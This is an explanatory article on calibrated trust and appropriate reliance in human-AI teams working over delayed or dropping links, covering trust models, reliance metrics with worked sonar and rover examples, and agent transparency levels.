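# Trust and transparency in human-AI teams working over slow or unreliable links

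## What is calibrated trust, and how do people come to trust an AI teammate?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. Examples include a navigator and a photographer who share a drone with a software pilot, and a rescue crew working with a robot it has sent into a collapsed building. In many of these teams, the people and the AI system work far apart, over a link that is slow, carries little data or drops out. A person with a good link can watch the AI system work, question it and step in. When the link is bad, the person has to decide whether to go along with the AI system based on whatever information last got through, and that decision depends largely on trust. Researchers have studied this kind of trust since at least the 1980s, first in industrial automation and later in robots and AI advisers, often in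 laboratories where people saw each result immediately.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that calling people and AI systems a "team" may mislead users about what designers can deliver, and that a name such as "supertool" makes it clearer that people stay in control. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report from the US National Academies, keeps the word "team" but requires interdependence. A soldier and a map are not a team, however heavily the soldier relies on the map, because the map has no role of its own in the task. The chapter concedes that the AI systems of the day fell well short of a good teammate, and it denies that being on a team gives an AI system the same authority as a person. This does not fully answer Shneiderman's concern, because a person who hears "teammate" may start out with expectations that nothing in the AI system's record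 supports.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. Trust is a person's expectation that the AI system will help achieve their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to loss. Someone who can see everything, or who has nothing to lose, has little need of trust. Lee and See also point out that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation becomes impractical. Teams on a poor link are usually in that position.

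Reliance is what the person does, by accepting the AI system's advice or leaving a task to it. It often doesn't match how much the person trusts the system. For example, an imaginary officer on a survey ship has an underwater robot that has identified seabed objects correctly for weeks. She fully expects it to be right about the object ahead, but its answer will take ten minutes to arrive and the ship must turn in four. She steers by her own chart, so she doesn't rely on the robot this time despite her high trust in it. A week later, she is short of crew and relies on a second robot to run a survey line because nobody else can, even though she doesn't trust it much.

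Lee and See explain such cases with a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An experiment that counts how often people accept advice therefore measures reliance, and it measures trust only if nothing else influences the decision.

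Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the AI system can do in the situation. The idea goes back to Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a supervisor must set trust to a level corresponding to the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, 2022). People who trust a system too much tend towards overreliance and accept wrong output, while people who trust it too little tend towards underreliance and reject correct output. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

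Trust can be about right overall and still be of little use. A general belief that a rover is "pretty good" will not help if the rover drives well but picks rock samples badly, or if it drove well until a dust storm began. Trust also needs what Lee and See call specificity, which means that it should attach to a particular function and change when conditions change the AI system's ability. Cancro and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy figures. A supervisor who knows that an AI system scored 99% in testing still does not know whether the current case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong. Specificity in time is the hard part over a poor link, because conditions can change well before the person hears about it.

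Appropriate reliance means relying on the AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong, and researchers have several formulas for scoring it. Calibrated trust helps people do this but does not guarantee that the team performs better. *Trusting AI Teammates* (National Academies, 2022) cites experiments with conflicting results. The reason it gives is that if the person and the AI system tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to doubt the AI system does not help, because the person has no better answer.

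### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting automation into three categories. *Performance* is what the system does and has done, including how reliable it has been and how well it serves the operator's goals. *Process* is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. These categories mirror ability, integrity and benevolence in an older scheme for trust between people. Lee and See map more than a dozen earlier accounts onto their three categories.

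People use one basis for trust to infer another. An operator who watches a robot slow down at every blind corner (performance) may infer that it follows a rule about caution (process), and someone who knows what a system was built for (purpose) can guess roughly how it will behave. Trust suffers when the system then behaves differently from what they inferred. Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases but can collapse quickly when it has only one. It is also less fragile when it rests on an understanding of the other party's motives than when it rests on reliability alone, though Lee and See draw on a 1985 study of close personal relationships for this claim, and the result may not carry over unchanged to a software pilot.

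Of the three grounds for trust, a poor link most weakens performance, because evidence of it has to come through the link, result by result. A person can learn about process and purpose beforehand, in training or from documentation, and keep that knowledge when the messages stop. Teams on bad links therefore probably rely more on process and purpose than teams whose members can watch each other work. This is an inference from the scheme, and none of the experiments described below tested it.

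### Trust before any shared history

People have some trust in an AI system before it has done anything. The National Academies committee cites a framework by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) with three layers: dispositional trust, which is a person's general readiness to trust; situational trust, which depends on the circumstances; and learned trust, which comes from experience with the system. The most important distinction for what follows is between the trust people bring to a system and the trust they learn by using it.

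People's trust in an AI teammate depends partly on their temperament, their experience with similar machines, and what they have heard through reputation and gossip. A general readiness to trust has most influence when a situation is ambiguous, and Lee and See report that its influence fades as a relationship develops. Professional background also matters. In a 1996 study, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. People with a trusting disposition are not necessarily careless. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. The result surprised researchers, and it may be that trusting people adjust better once they have evidence.

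Members of a newly formed team have little shared history on which to base trust. A disaster response team, for example, may first meet on the morning it deploys. Such teams rely on what organisational researchers call *swift trust*. Members trust one another from the start because of their roles and the institution that put them there, then confirm or withdraw that trust as the work proceeds. Lee and See describe the same mechanism, without using the name, when they explain that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. For an AI teammate, the equivalent would be a certificate, the maker's name, or the fact that one's own organisation chose to field it.

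The idea of swift trust comes from human-only teams, and Lee and See found very little research on how the organisational setting shapes trust in automation. A poor link is another reason for caution, because swift trust is provisional and early results correct it. If few early results arrive, a person may keep trusting or doubting the AI system for a long time on its credentials alone.

### How trust in a simulated AI pilot fell over time

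*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that followed trust across two long sessions. Forty-four people formed 22 teams, each with a navigator and a photographer, who photographed targets from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The researchers told them that a synthetic agent was flying it, but the pilot was a trained experimenter in another room, using a restricted vocabulary over text chat. A study in which a hidden person plays the AI system like this is called a Wizard of Oz study. The link worked well throughout.

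Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, four in the first session and six in the second, one or two weeks later. The experimenters injected failures as the missions went on. Some affected the displays, and in others the pilot misunderstood a message or did the wrong thing. Near the end of the tenth mission, a simulated cyber-attack sent the aircraft towards enemy territory while the pilot denied it. The participants filled in a 25-item trust questionnaire after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. These scores do not measure how far people relied on the pilot or how well calibrated their trust was.

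The same paper reports that trust in the pilot was lowest in the low-performing teams, and McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) repeat the claim in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*. This claim deserves less weight than the fall in trust over time. Of the 25 items, the 2019 paper reports one about the pilot on which the groups differed, which asked whether participants would tell it about a mistake they had made, even if they could not monitor what it did. Low-performing teams averaged 3.31 on that item, medium teams 4.35 and high-performing teams 3.79, so the best teams were not the most trusting. Across all items, trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper also describes the scale inconsistently, with 1 as "strongly agree" in one place and "strongly disagree" in another. Even if trust was lowest in the low-performing teams, the data cannot show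 whether low trust made teams perform badly or bad performance lowered trust. McNeese and colleagues write in one passage of their discussion that low trust causes performance problems, but leave the question open in another.

Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, analysed what appear to be the same 22 teams and again found that trust in the pilot declined between sessions. They interpreted this as appropriate calibration, with people trusting the pilot less because it kept failing. The study's design makes that hard to confirm. The pilot failed once per mission from the second mission onwards, so it performed about as well in the second session as in the first, at least until the cyber-attack. The decline would therefore be a correction only if people had trusted the pilot too much at first, and nobody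 gave them the trust questionnaire before the first mission. The second questionnaire also came straight after the cyber-attack, which may have affected the answers.

Demir and colleagues found that teams with moderate trust in the pilot recovered from its failures more often than teams with very high or very low trust, although trust explained only about 12% of the variation in recovery. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Grimm and colleagues on a similar task, in which trust and reliance fell in high-performing teams and stayed about level in low-performing ones. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that trust in a fallible AI teammate can drop over hours of work, but it is much less clear how the drop relates to team performance.

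### Counting successes and failures

A simple model shows how such a fall can come about. Let *a* stand for the successes a person has counted and *b* for the failures, each with a starting value that represents the trust the person brought along. Then

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Every success adds one to *a* and every failure adds one to *b*. Someone who starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 has a trust of 0.5 and behaves as if they had already seen two successes and two failures. The two numbers define a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the formula gives its average. The curve narrows as *a* + *b* grows, so the model represents both the level of trust and the amount of evidence behind it. Early events also change trust more than later ones. One failure at the start lowers this person's trust from 0.50 to 0.40, but after eight successes and two failures, the next failure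 lowers it only from 0.71 to 0.67.

The main change in published models is that a failure usually counts for more than a success. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) let each success add *w*ₛ to *a* and each failure add *w*𝒻 to *b*, with both weights fitted to the individual. They used data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while checking images for threats, with alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each person had rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most of them, the failure weight was larger than the success weight.

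The weights have a lasting effect. If the AI system succeeds with probability *r*, then after many tasks the model's trust settles at

*r w*ₛ / (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*𝒻)

This equals *r* when the two weights are equal. With Guo and Yang's example weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, a person's trust in an AI system that is right 80% of the time settles at about 0.62, however long they work with it. If trust is read as an estimate of reliability, the person permanently undertrusts the system. That lower trust may still be sensible if a failure harms the person more than a success helps them.

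*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) modelled people's trust in a robot clearing a table and found that a failure reduced trust more when trust was higher. In the counting model, too, a failure lowers a high average more than a low one for the same amount of evidence.

Guo and Yang's model predicted participants' reported trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, which Guo and Yang had simplified to use only the robot's record of success and failure, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. But the fit was uneven. Some participants' trust rose and fell in ways the model could not predict, and four people reported almost no trust throughout.

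A more recent result fits the model less well. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people decided whether to use an AI system's answers to grammar, travel and image questions. In each trial, people learned immediately whether the system had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. Those ratings measure an expectation, which is close to trust, while the choice to use the answer measures reliance. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials. On average, ratings changed about half as much as a counting rule with equal weights would predict, but when they did change, they changed by nearly the full amount. Trust may therefore stay the same through several results and then jump. A jump was more likely when the result was further from what the person had expected. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged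 rating may hide a small change that the person did not bother to report.

*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that estimates a person's trust while they work, also builds on the beta distribution and treats uncertainty as separate from belief and disbelief. Uncertainty starts at 0.5 for people whose questionnaire answers indicate low initial trust, and at 0.15 for those with high initial trust. However, the testbed updates its estimate by counting how often a person accepts or rejects advice, which measures reliance rather than trust. It would therefore lower its estimate for the survey officer who trusted a robot but ignored it because its answer would come too late.

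### What a poor link does to the count

The counting model relies on task outcomes, and Guo and Yang assume that each outcome is available immediately after the task. They leave delayed results to future research. A link can break that assumption through high *latency*, the time between sending a message and its arrival, or low *bandwidth*, the amount of data the link can carry per second. It can also do so through *message loss*, when individual messages fail to arrive while the link is otherwise up, or an *outage*, a period in which no messages get through.

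Distance sets a minimum latency that no equipment can reduce. The figures below are calculated from path length and signal speed. Real links add processing and queueing time.

| Link | Path | Signal speed | One-way latency | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars, planets at their closest | about 55 million km | 300,000 km/s (radio) | about 3 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| Earth to Mars, planets at their farthest | about 400 million km | 300,000 km/s | about 22 minutes | about 44 minutes |
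| Underwater acoustic link | 10 km | about 1.5 km/s (sound in seawater) | about 7 seconds | about 13 seconds |
| Geostationary satellite | about 36,000 km up and the same down | 300,000 km/s | about 0.24 seconds | about 0.48 seconds |

Underwater vehicles communicate by sound because seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, but sound travels about 200,000 times slower than radio waves. Low bandwidth adds further delay. At 10,000 bits per second, for example, a one-megabyte photograph would take more than 13 minutes to send, while a line of text would take a fraction of a second. A person on such a link may learn that a task succeeded long before seeing any evidence of how. Outages often have physical causes, such as a planet's rotation carrying a rover out of view.

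The following example illustrates the effect on trust, using numbers that do not come from an experiment. A person starts at *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, and the AI system then succeeds in 8 of 10 tasks. In the first case, the person sees every outcome. In the other cases, only five reports arrive, four of success and one of failure, and the person either ignores the five unreported tasks or counts them as failures. The last column repeats the calculation with each failure weighted 2.5 times as heavily as a success, the ratio in Guo and Yang's example.

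| What the person counts | *a* | *b* | Trust | Spread (standard deviation) | Trust if failures weigh 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 outcomes | 10 | 4 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| The 5 reported outcomes only | 6 | 3 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| The 5 reported, and 5 silent tasks as failures | 6 | 8 | 6/14 = 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Losing half the reports does little harm by itself. Trust ends slightly lower and rests on less evidence, because the person has had less reason to move away from where they started. The harm comes from how the person interprets the silence. Someone who treats every missing report as a failure counts four successes as failures. They also end up more confident in their wrong estimate than someone who ignores the missing reports is in theirs, because the model now has ten outcomes to use instead of five. Giving failures more weight widens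 the difference between the two people's trust. Counting silence as failure is sometimes reasonable, though. A robot that has fallen into a crevasse also stops reporting, so where breakdowns are a common cause of silence, a missing report is evidence of trouble.

A teammate with a better view can fill in part of the record. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the counting model to trust learned second-hand. When one person tells another how much they trust a robot, the listener's own trust moves towards that figure by an amount that depends on the size of the difference and how much the listener trusts the speaker. Suppose the person whose trust is 0.43 hears from a colleague who saw all ten outcomes and whose trust is 0.71. If the listener trusts the colleague at 0.8, and the model's gain for good news is set at 10 for illustration, the listener's trust rises to about 0.51.

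To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%, over a working link. After each session, the partners told each other how much they trusted the drone they had just used. The extended model fitted the reported trust more closely than a version limited to direct experience. Its typical errors for the two drones were 0.057 and 0.082, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for the limited version. Some improvement was inevitable, because the extended model has two more adjustable numbers per drone for each person and the researchers judged it on the same data they had fitted it to. The model also assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully.

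## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Most of the experiments described so far asked people how much they trusted an AI system. A trust rating cannot show whether their reliance was appropriate. Researchers also need a record of what the person did in each case, and to know whether the AI system was right. A poor link can make both kinds of information hard to collect.

### Ratings, behaviour and results

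A trust questionnaire is a cheap way to ask people directly about their trust, but it may miss differences in how they act on advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. Half of them also saw explanations alongside the advice. Participants then rated four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. Reported trust was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without. But when a person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, people with explanations switched to the advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for people without them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

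Other questionnaires predict behaviour somewhat better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The answers therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following advice, and how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they were right to follow it.

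Behavioural measures avoid self-report, but each has several possible readings:

- *Acceptance* is how often the final decision matches the advice. It includes cases where the person would have made that decision anyway.
- *Switching* is how often the person changes their mind after seeing the advice. It leaves out those coincidences but counts a change for the worse in the same way as a change for the better.
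- *Monitoring* is how often the person checks on the AI system or looks at the evidence behind its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence more reported relying on the AI system less. But a careful person may check a system they trust, and a busy one may skip checking a system they doubt.
- *Intervention* is how often the person overrides the AI system or takes over. Few interventions can mean high trust, good performance by the AI system, or an operator who isn't paying attention.

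Organisations usually care about team outcomes, such as accuracy or mission success. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone. Their participants did not meet this standard. With explanations, people's accuracy went from 53.9% before the advice to 56.3% after it, and the difference between team and individual accuracy was not significant. But team outcomes also depend on skill, luck and the difficulty of the task, so a poor result alone does not show that reliance was the problem.

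In teams with several people, a single trust score can hide disagreement. If one operator's trust in a robot is 0.9 and another's is 0.3, the average of 0.6 describes neither. Researchers also need to measure teams over time. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies published between 2007 and 2024. Most concerned the division of roles and coordination, and far fewer looked at how teams form or improve over the long term.

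### Deciding twice

To separate influence from coincidence, researchers ask people to decide twice. The person makes a decision alone, sees the AI system's advice, and then makes a final decision. The procedure comes from research on how people use advice from one another. Schemmer and colleagues use it to calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

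relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept / cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect score. They leave out cases where the person's first decision matches the AI system's advice, because if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the system or on themselves.

Suppose a sonar analyst labels 100 seabed objects as rock or wreckage, sees an underwater robot's label for each, and decides again. She and the robot agree on 55 objects, 45 of them correctly, and she keeps all 55 answers. They disagree on the other 45. The robot is right about 30 of these, and she switches to its label for 21. She was right about the remaining 15, and she keeps her answer for 6.

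| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the advice | (55 + 21 + 9) / 100 | 85% |
| Switching when the two disagree | (21 + 9) / 45 | 67% |
| Correct final answers | (45 + 21 + 6) / 100 | 72% |
| Relative AI reliance | 21 / 30 | 0.70 |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 / 15 | 0.40 |

The relative self-reliance of 0.40 shows overreliance, because the analyst gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice in 9 of 15 cases. The acceptance and switching rates do not show this.

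Adding the two ratios gives a rough test of whether a person can tell good advice from bad. In a task with two possible answers, someone who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would average 0.70 for relative AI reliance and 0.30 for relative self-reliance, a total of 1. A total above 1 means the person switches more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The analyst's total is 1.10, so she does only slightly better than chance.

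This test changes the interpretation of the hotel review experiment. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's advice in 29.6% of cases when it was right (the relative AI reliance) and in 28.1% when it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 71.9%). They were reluctant to switch at all and showed almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, people did a little better, switching in 38.9% of cases when the advice was right and 30.6% when it was wrong.

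One ratio can also improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A single pooled score would hide these opposite effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but without evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI system is usually right, a pooled score will rise whenever people accept more of its advice.

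### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

The analyst overrelied on the robot, but she would have scored 75 instead of 72 if she had accepted its answer every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same apparent contradiction in published research. Teams that did worse than their AI system alone seemed to have relied on it too little, but most of their individual errors came from accepting wrong advice.

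Their solution is to separate how often a person relies on the AI system from how well they choose the cases. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that the person follows the AI system when the two disagree. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- the *baseline*, which is the better of always following the AI system and never following it;
- the *benchmark*, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each is to be right;
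- the *constrained benchmark*, which is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get at the person's own reliance level.

Suppose the robot is good at identifying objects on flat sand and bad at it among boulders. Of the analyst's 45 disagreements, 27 are on sand, where the robot is right in 24. The other 18 are among boulders, where it is right in only 6. Counting one point per correct answer in these 45 cases, the scores are:

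| Decision-maker | Follows the robot in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot (baseline) | 45 cases | 30 |
| Ideal: follows it on sand only (benchmark) | 27 cases | 24 + 12 = 36 |
| Ideal, but made to follow it 30 times (constrained benchmark) | 30 cases | 35 on average |
| The analyst | 30 cases | 27 |

The analyst falls 9 points short of the ideal. She loses only 1 of those points by relying on the robot three times too often, and the other 8 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 6 points, which gives a *reliance loss* of 1/6 = 0.17 and a *discrimination loss* of 8/6 = 1.33. Telling her to trust the robot less would therefore help very little, but telling her that it struggles among boulders could help a lot.

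Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that overreliance explained why the system's explanations did not improve performance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI system more than was ideal, but this lowered performance much less than relying on it in the wrong cases did. In a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was much better than the people. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the people, so the experiment could hardly have shown a team outperforming its AI system.

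The framework requires the person's own answer to each case and allows only a choice between that answer and the AI system's. It does not show whether a person misjudged the AI system or themselves. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same cases on which they scored it, which sets a standard no real person could meet. They report that their conclusions held with a more cautious estimate.

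### What researchers measure in practice

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten counted how often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the two ratios proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the AI system's influence had helped or harmed the decision. These approaches can classify the same event differently. If the sonar analyst and the robot are both wrong and she keeps her answer, the event is overreliance under the simple count but is excluded from the two ratios. The analyst therefore accepted wrong advice in 19 of 25 cases (76%) by the simple count, but in 9 of 15 (60%) by the two-ratio method.

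Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide twice, and 20 used novices. Most of this research uses one-off classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and Raees and Papangelis point out that it rarely follows reliance as it changes over time. Requiring a fixed right answer is also restrictive. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that a language model's output may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. They also looked for overreliance outside the laboratory by having three language models label 1,339 reports of AI incidents and counting only cases on which all three agreed. Incident reports cover real consequences, but only of failures that someone noticed and reported. They are also a poor way to find underreliance, because ignoring good advice seldom causes an incident.

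The kind of errors an AI system makes can matter as much as their number. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person worked with two AI systems and gave a diagnosis before and after each piece of advice. The researchers had trained one system on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so that it diagnosed dengue too often. They then selected 30 right and 30 wrong answers from each system, so the advice used in the study was equally accurate for both.

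| AI system | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Mostly dengue cases | 0.12 | 0.75 |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the lopsided errors and stopped listening, even when the advice was right. The ratios only partly fit this explanation. Participants corrected only 12% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, but they also gave up a quarter of their right answers when it was wrong, which people who had stopped listening altogether would not have done. Individuals also varied widely around these averages. Participants had also read that dengue is very rare in Europe, so rejecting a dengue diagnosis was reasonable given what they knew, even when the scoring counted it as underreliance.

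### Scoring reliance over a poor link

None of these experiments delayed the advice or interrupted the link, and the experimenters knew every right answer in advance. Each measure works less well when those conditions don't hold.

Researchers often have no first decision to record. If a robot's camera provides the only view of a flooded tunnel, the operator has no independent answer to compare with the robot's. If she has handed over the whole task, she doesn't make her own decision about each step. Researchers can then count only how often she accepts right and wrong advice, including when she would have reached the same answer without it. Latency sometimes makes a first decision easier to obtain, because a person waiting ten minutes for an answer has time to write down their own. But asking for it may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a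 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, and found that people who decided before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than people who saw it immediately.

Delay also makes it unclear what counts as right advice. Suppose a drone reports that a road is open, but a landslide blocks the road during the 20 minutes the report takes to arrive. A driver who ignores the report shows underreliance if the advice is scored by conditions when it was sent, but good judgement if it is scored by conditions when she received it. Scoring reliance fairly requires knowing the *age of information*, which is the time since the newest message received was generated, and judging the advice by the situation when the person decided whether to follow it.

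Missing outcomes widen the uncertainty in both ratios. Suppose the sonar analyst's 45 disagreements include 15 for which nobody learns the right answer. In the 30 known cases, she switched to right advice in 14 of 20 and kept a right answer in 4 of 10, so her relative AI reliance is still 0.70 and her relative self-reliance is still 0.40. In the unknown cases, she switched ten times and kept her answer five times. If all 15 choices were right, her relative AI reliance is 24/30 = 0.80 and her relative self-reliance is 9/15 = 0.60. If all 15 were wrong, they are 14/25 = 0.56 and 4/20 = 0.20. The known cases give reliable estimates only if outcomes go missing at random, which is unlikely when the terrain that blocks the signal also makes the robot's task harder.

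The behavioural measures have a different weakness. They assume that the person could have acted otherwise. Suppose a rover starts drilling during an outage, when its operator does not know about it and could not stop it. Her log will contain no intervention, but that is not evidence that she chose to rely on the rover at that moment. If she made such a choice, she made it earlier, when she allowed the rover to drill without asking. Researchers should measure that earlier decision by recording which tasks she handed over, for how long, and what she could have done instead. For the same reason, they should count checks and interventions per opportunity. Two status requests in ten minutes of contact suggest much closer monitoring than two in a full day. They should also count an override when the person sends it, since it may arrive too late to have any effect.

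People can answer questionnaires during an outage. For studying calibration, asking for a probability, such as the chance that the robot will finish its survey line, is more useful than asking whether people agree with a general statement. Researchers can record the probability before contact is lost and compare it with the outcome weeks later. If a person is well calibrated, events they rated at 80% should happen about 80% of the time over many tasks. This method works only if researchers eventually learn the outcomes.

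### Inferring trust from a message log

A remote team usually has one record even when everything else is missing: the list of who sent which message and when. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, use that list to estimate a person's trust in each robot. Their model assigns a rate to every possible message, such as a status request from the operator to robot 1:

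rate = base rate × exp(*θ*₁*S*₁ + *θ*₂*S*₂ + …)

Each *S* is something that might affect how often the message occurs, such as how often similar messages have occurred before or how much the operator trusts the robot. Each *θ* is the strength of that effect. For example, if operators who trust the robot more ask fewer questions, the *θ* for trust is negative for status requests.

In a practice session, the person works with the robots and then rates their trust in each on a ten-point scale. The model uses those ratings and the message log to estimate the *θ* values. During the real task, it uses these values and Bayes' rule to update its estimate of trust from new messages and the intervals between them. If the total rate of all possible messages is *R*, the probability of receiving no message for a time *t* is exp(−*Rt*).

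Li and Zhang tested the method with 16 students, who directed two simulated robots in a search and rescue game. When the robots used the trust estimates to decide how independently to act and when to explain themselves, teams succeeded more often and students sent fewer commands than when the robots' independence was fixed. This is evidence that the whole system helped, but it does not validate the trust estimates. The explanations and other attempts to repair trust might have produced the benefit on their own, and Li and Zhang report no comparison between the estimates and students' own ratings of trust during the task. They also did not vary delay or outages.

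An outage could badly distort the model's estimate of trust, because the model counts silence as evidence of trust. Suppose a distrustful operator asks for a status report every two minutes on average, a trusting one asks every ten, and the robot initially treats the two as equally likely. It then receives no requests for ten minutes. The probability of that silence is exp(−5), or 0.7%, for the distrustful operator and exp(−1), or 37%, for the trusting one, so the robot calculates a 98% probability that its operator trusts it. But if the link was down for nine of those minutes, the operator may have been trying to get through the whole time. Only the remaining minute of silence counts as evidence, and the correct probability is 60%.

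The correction is simple if the robot knows when the link was down, and Li and Zhang mention that such a model could include restrictions on the communication channel. Senders would also need to time-stamp their messages so that varying latency does not look like hesitation. The method needs little bandwidth because the log already exists, but it needs practice data and trust ratings from each operator beforehand, which a newly formed team would not have.

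## Does transparency improve calibration when the link is good?

Transparency means making an AI system's state, goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty visible to its teammates. Designers hope that people who can see these things will rely on the system when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Experiments over good links support that hope for some tasks, mainly those where people could compare the display with something they already knew. In other tasks, extra information made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at spotting errors. Most of these experiments measured reliance or self-reported trust, and very few measured calibration directly.

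### Displays and explanations

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides transparency into two parts. *Display transparency* shows people what the AI system is doing in real time. *Explainability* is the system's ability to give reasons for its actions or advice, usually after it has chosen them. Suppose a drone turns back halfway through a search. A display might show that it is returning to base with 41% of its battery left. An explanation would add that flying into a headwind had used more power than planned and that the drone must keep a fifth of its charge in reserve.

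The committee behind the report expects people in fast-moving work to make decisions mainly from the display. Explanations help them later by improving their mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves. An operator who has learned about the reserve will expect the drone back early on the next windy day. When there is time to read an explanation before deciding, it can also affect the decision at hand. This is the committee's opinion, not an experimental result. In practice, displays and explanations overlap, because a live display can include a short reason.

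### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a model from the US Army Research Laboratory that several of the experiments below build on. The model starts from situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It then applies the same three questions to the AI system itself.

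A later review, Chen and colleagues' *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and can reroute around obstacles. The messages in this table are invented examples of what such a robot might report at each level.

| Level | Content | What the vehicle might report |
|---|---|---|
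| 1 | State, goals and actions | Carrying water to the rally point, 900 m away. Fallen tree across the road. Turning onto the north track. |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Arriving on time takes priority over saving battery. The tree is too high to climb, and the south track is flooded. |
| 3 | Projected results and uncertainty | Arrival at 14:20, eight minutes late, with 35% battery. The track may be soft after rain, which could add another 12 minutes. |

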